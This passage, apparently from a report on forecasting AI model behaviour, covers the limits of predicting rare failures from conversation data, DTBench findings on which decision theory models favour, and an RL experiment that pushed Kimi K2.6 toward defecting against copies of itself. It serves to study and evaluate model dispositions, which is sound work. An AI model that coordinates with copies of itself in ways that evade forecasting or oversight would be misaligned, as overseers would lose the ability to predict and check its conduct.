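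Outside researchers don't have access to a developer's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When the WildChat forecasts were used to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 64% of the time, slightly better than chance.

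Neither kind of data reveals much about very rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing a case. Old conversations also can't show what people will ask of a model that can do something entirely new. Williams and colleagues warn that their results, which come from a series of similar models, are not evidence that the method would work for such a model.

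### How AI models answer Newcomb-like problems

Models also have tendencies in how they reason about copies of themselves and about agents that can predict them. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a benchmark for this in 2024. According to Epoch AI, its current form, DTBench, has 407 questions with correct answers, such as what causal decision theory recommends in a given situation, and 130 questions about what the model itself would choose. Oesterheld and colleagues found that models that did better on the first kind tended to favour evidential decision theory on the second. Anthropic found the same for its recent models, and that both accuracy and the preference for evidential decision theory rose when it let a model reason for longer.

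Evidential decision theory often gives the same answer as functional decision theory, and DTBench doesn't score the two separately, so this trend isn't enough to predict that the next model will follow evidential decision theory even more closely. Anthropic examined 102 answers in which Mythos 5 had worked out what functional decision theory or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that this agreed with the evidential answer, and it always gave that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that the two theories disagreed, and it followed functional decision theory in 10.

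In one of these problems, a perfect predictor blackmails a company. It sends a letter demanding $100 million in exactly two cases: when no scandal is coming and the company will pay, or when a scandal that will cost $150 million is coming and the company will refuse. If a letter arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal. If scandals happen 1% of the time, a company that pays whenever it gets a letter loses 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 150 = $100.5 million on average, while one that always refuses loses 0.01 × 150 = $1.5 million. Mythos 5 refused to pay, whereas a forecaster who had labelled it an evidential reasoner would have predicted that it would pay.

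Mythos 5 also recognised the problem and recalled which answer its inventors had defended, so its choice may partly reflect its training text. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test of leading models from early 2026, found that all of them took one box in Newcomb's problem and chose to smoke despite the lesion. One suggested explanation for this agreement is that these answers are common in the text the models were trained on. But Cooper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking in a DTBench question that has the structure of the smoking lesion in another form. A model's answer to the famous version of a problem may therefore be a poor guide to what it does when it meets the same structure in practice.

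One model's statements are also weak evidence about a related model's behaviour. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note from August 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both named functional decision theory as the correct theory in 100 out of 100 attempts. That theory recommends cooperating with an exact copy. But GPT 5.4 mini, a smaller, earlier model from the same company as GPT-5.6 Sol, always defected in Kundu and colleagues' experiment, even at 100% similarity.

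The research note's main experiment changed one model's tendency through training. Kimi K2.6, one of the six models that always cooperated with sufficiently similar players, played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1. The training sampled 16 answers to each problem, scored each against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

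Suppose eight of the 16 answers cooperate. Each of these is paired with seven other cooperating answers and eight defecting ones, and averages (7 − 8)/15 = −0.07 points. Each defecting answer is paired with eight cooperating answers and seven defecting ones, and averages 16/15 = 1.07 points. The training therefore makes defection more likely, and the same happens with any mixture of answers. Yet each copy gets 0 if they all defect and 1 if they all cooperate.

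After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. On DTBench's questions about its own choices, 24 answers moved from the evidential to the causal side and 2 moved the other way. Although the model had the same original training and faced the same questions, a forecaster relying on records of the original Kimi would have got many of the answers wrong. The experiment was designed to make this effect easy to produce, and its authors think a developer is very unlikely to train a released model directly on such games. They expect the pressure towards causal reasoning to be weaker and noisier in more varied training with other agents.

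Even the new tendency depended on the wording of the question. Before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating with a copy in a prisoner's dilemma is irrational, and afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 attempts. But when asked whether LessWrong, an online forum where cooperation is the popular answer, recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it answered no every time, before and after training.
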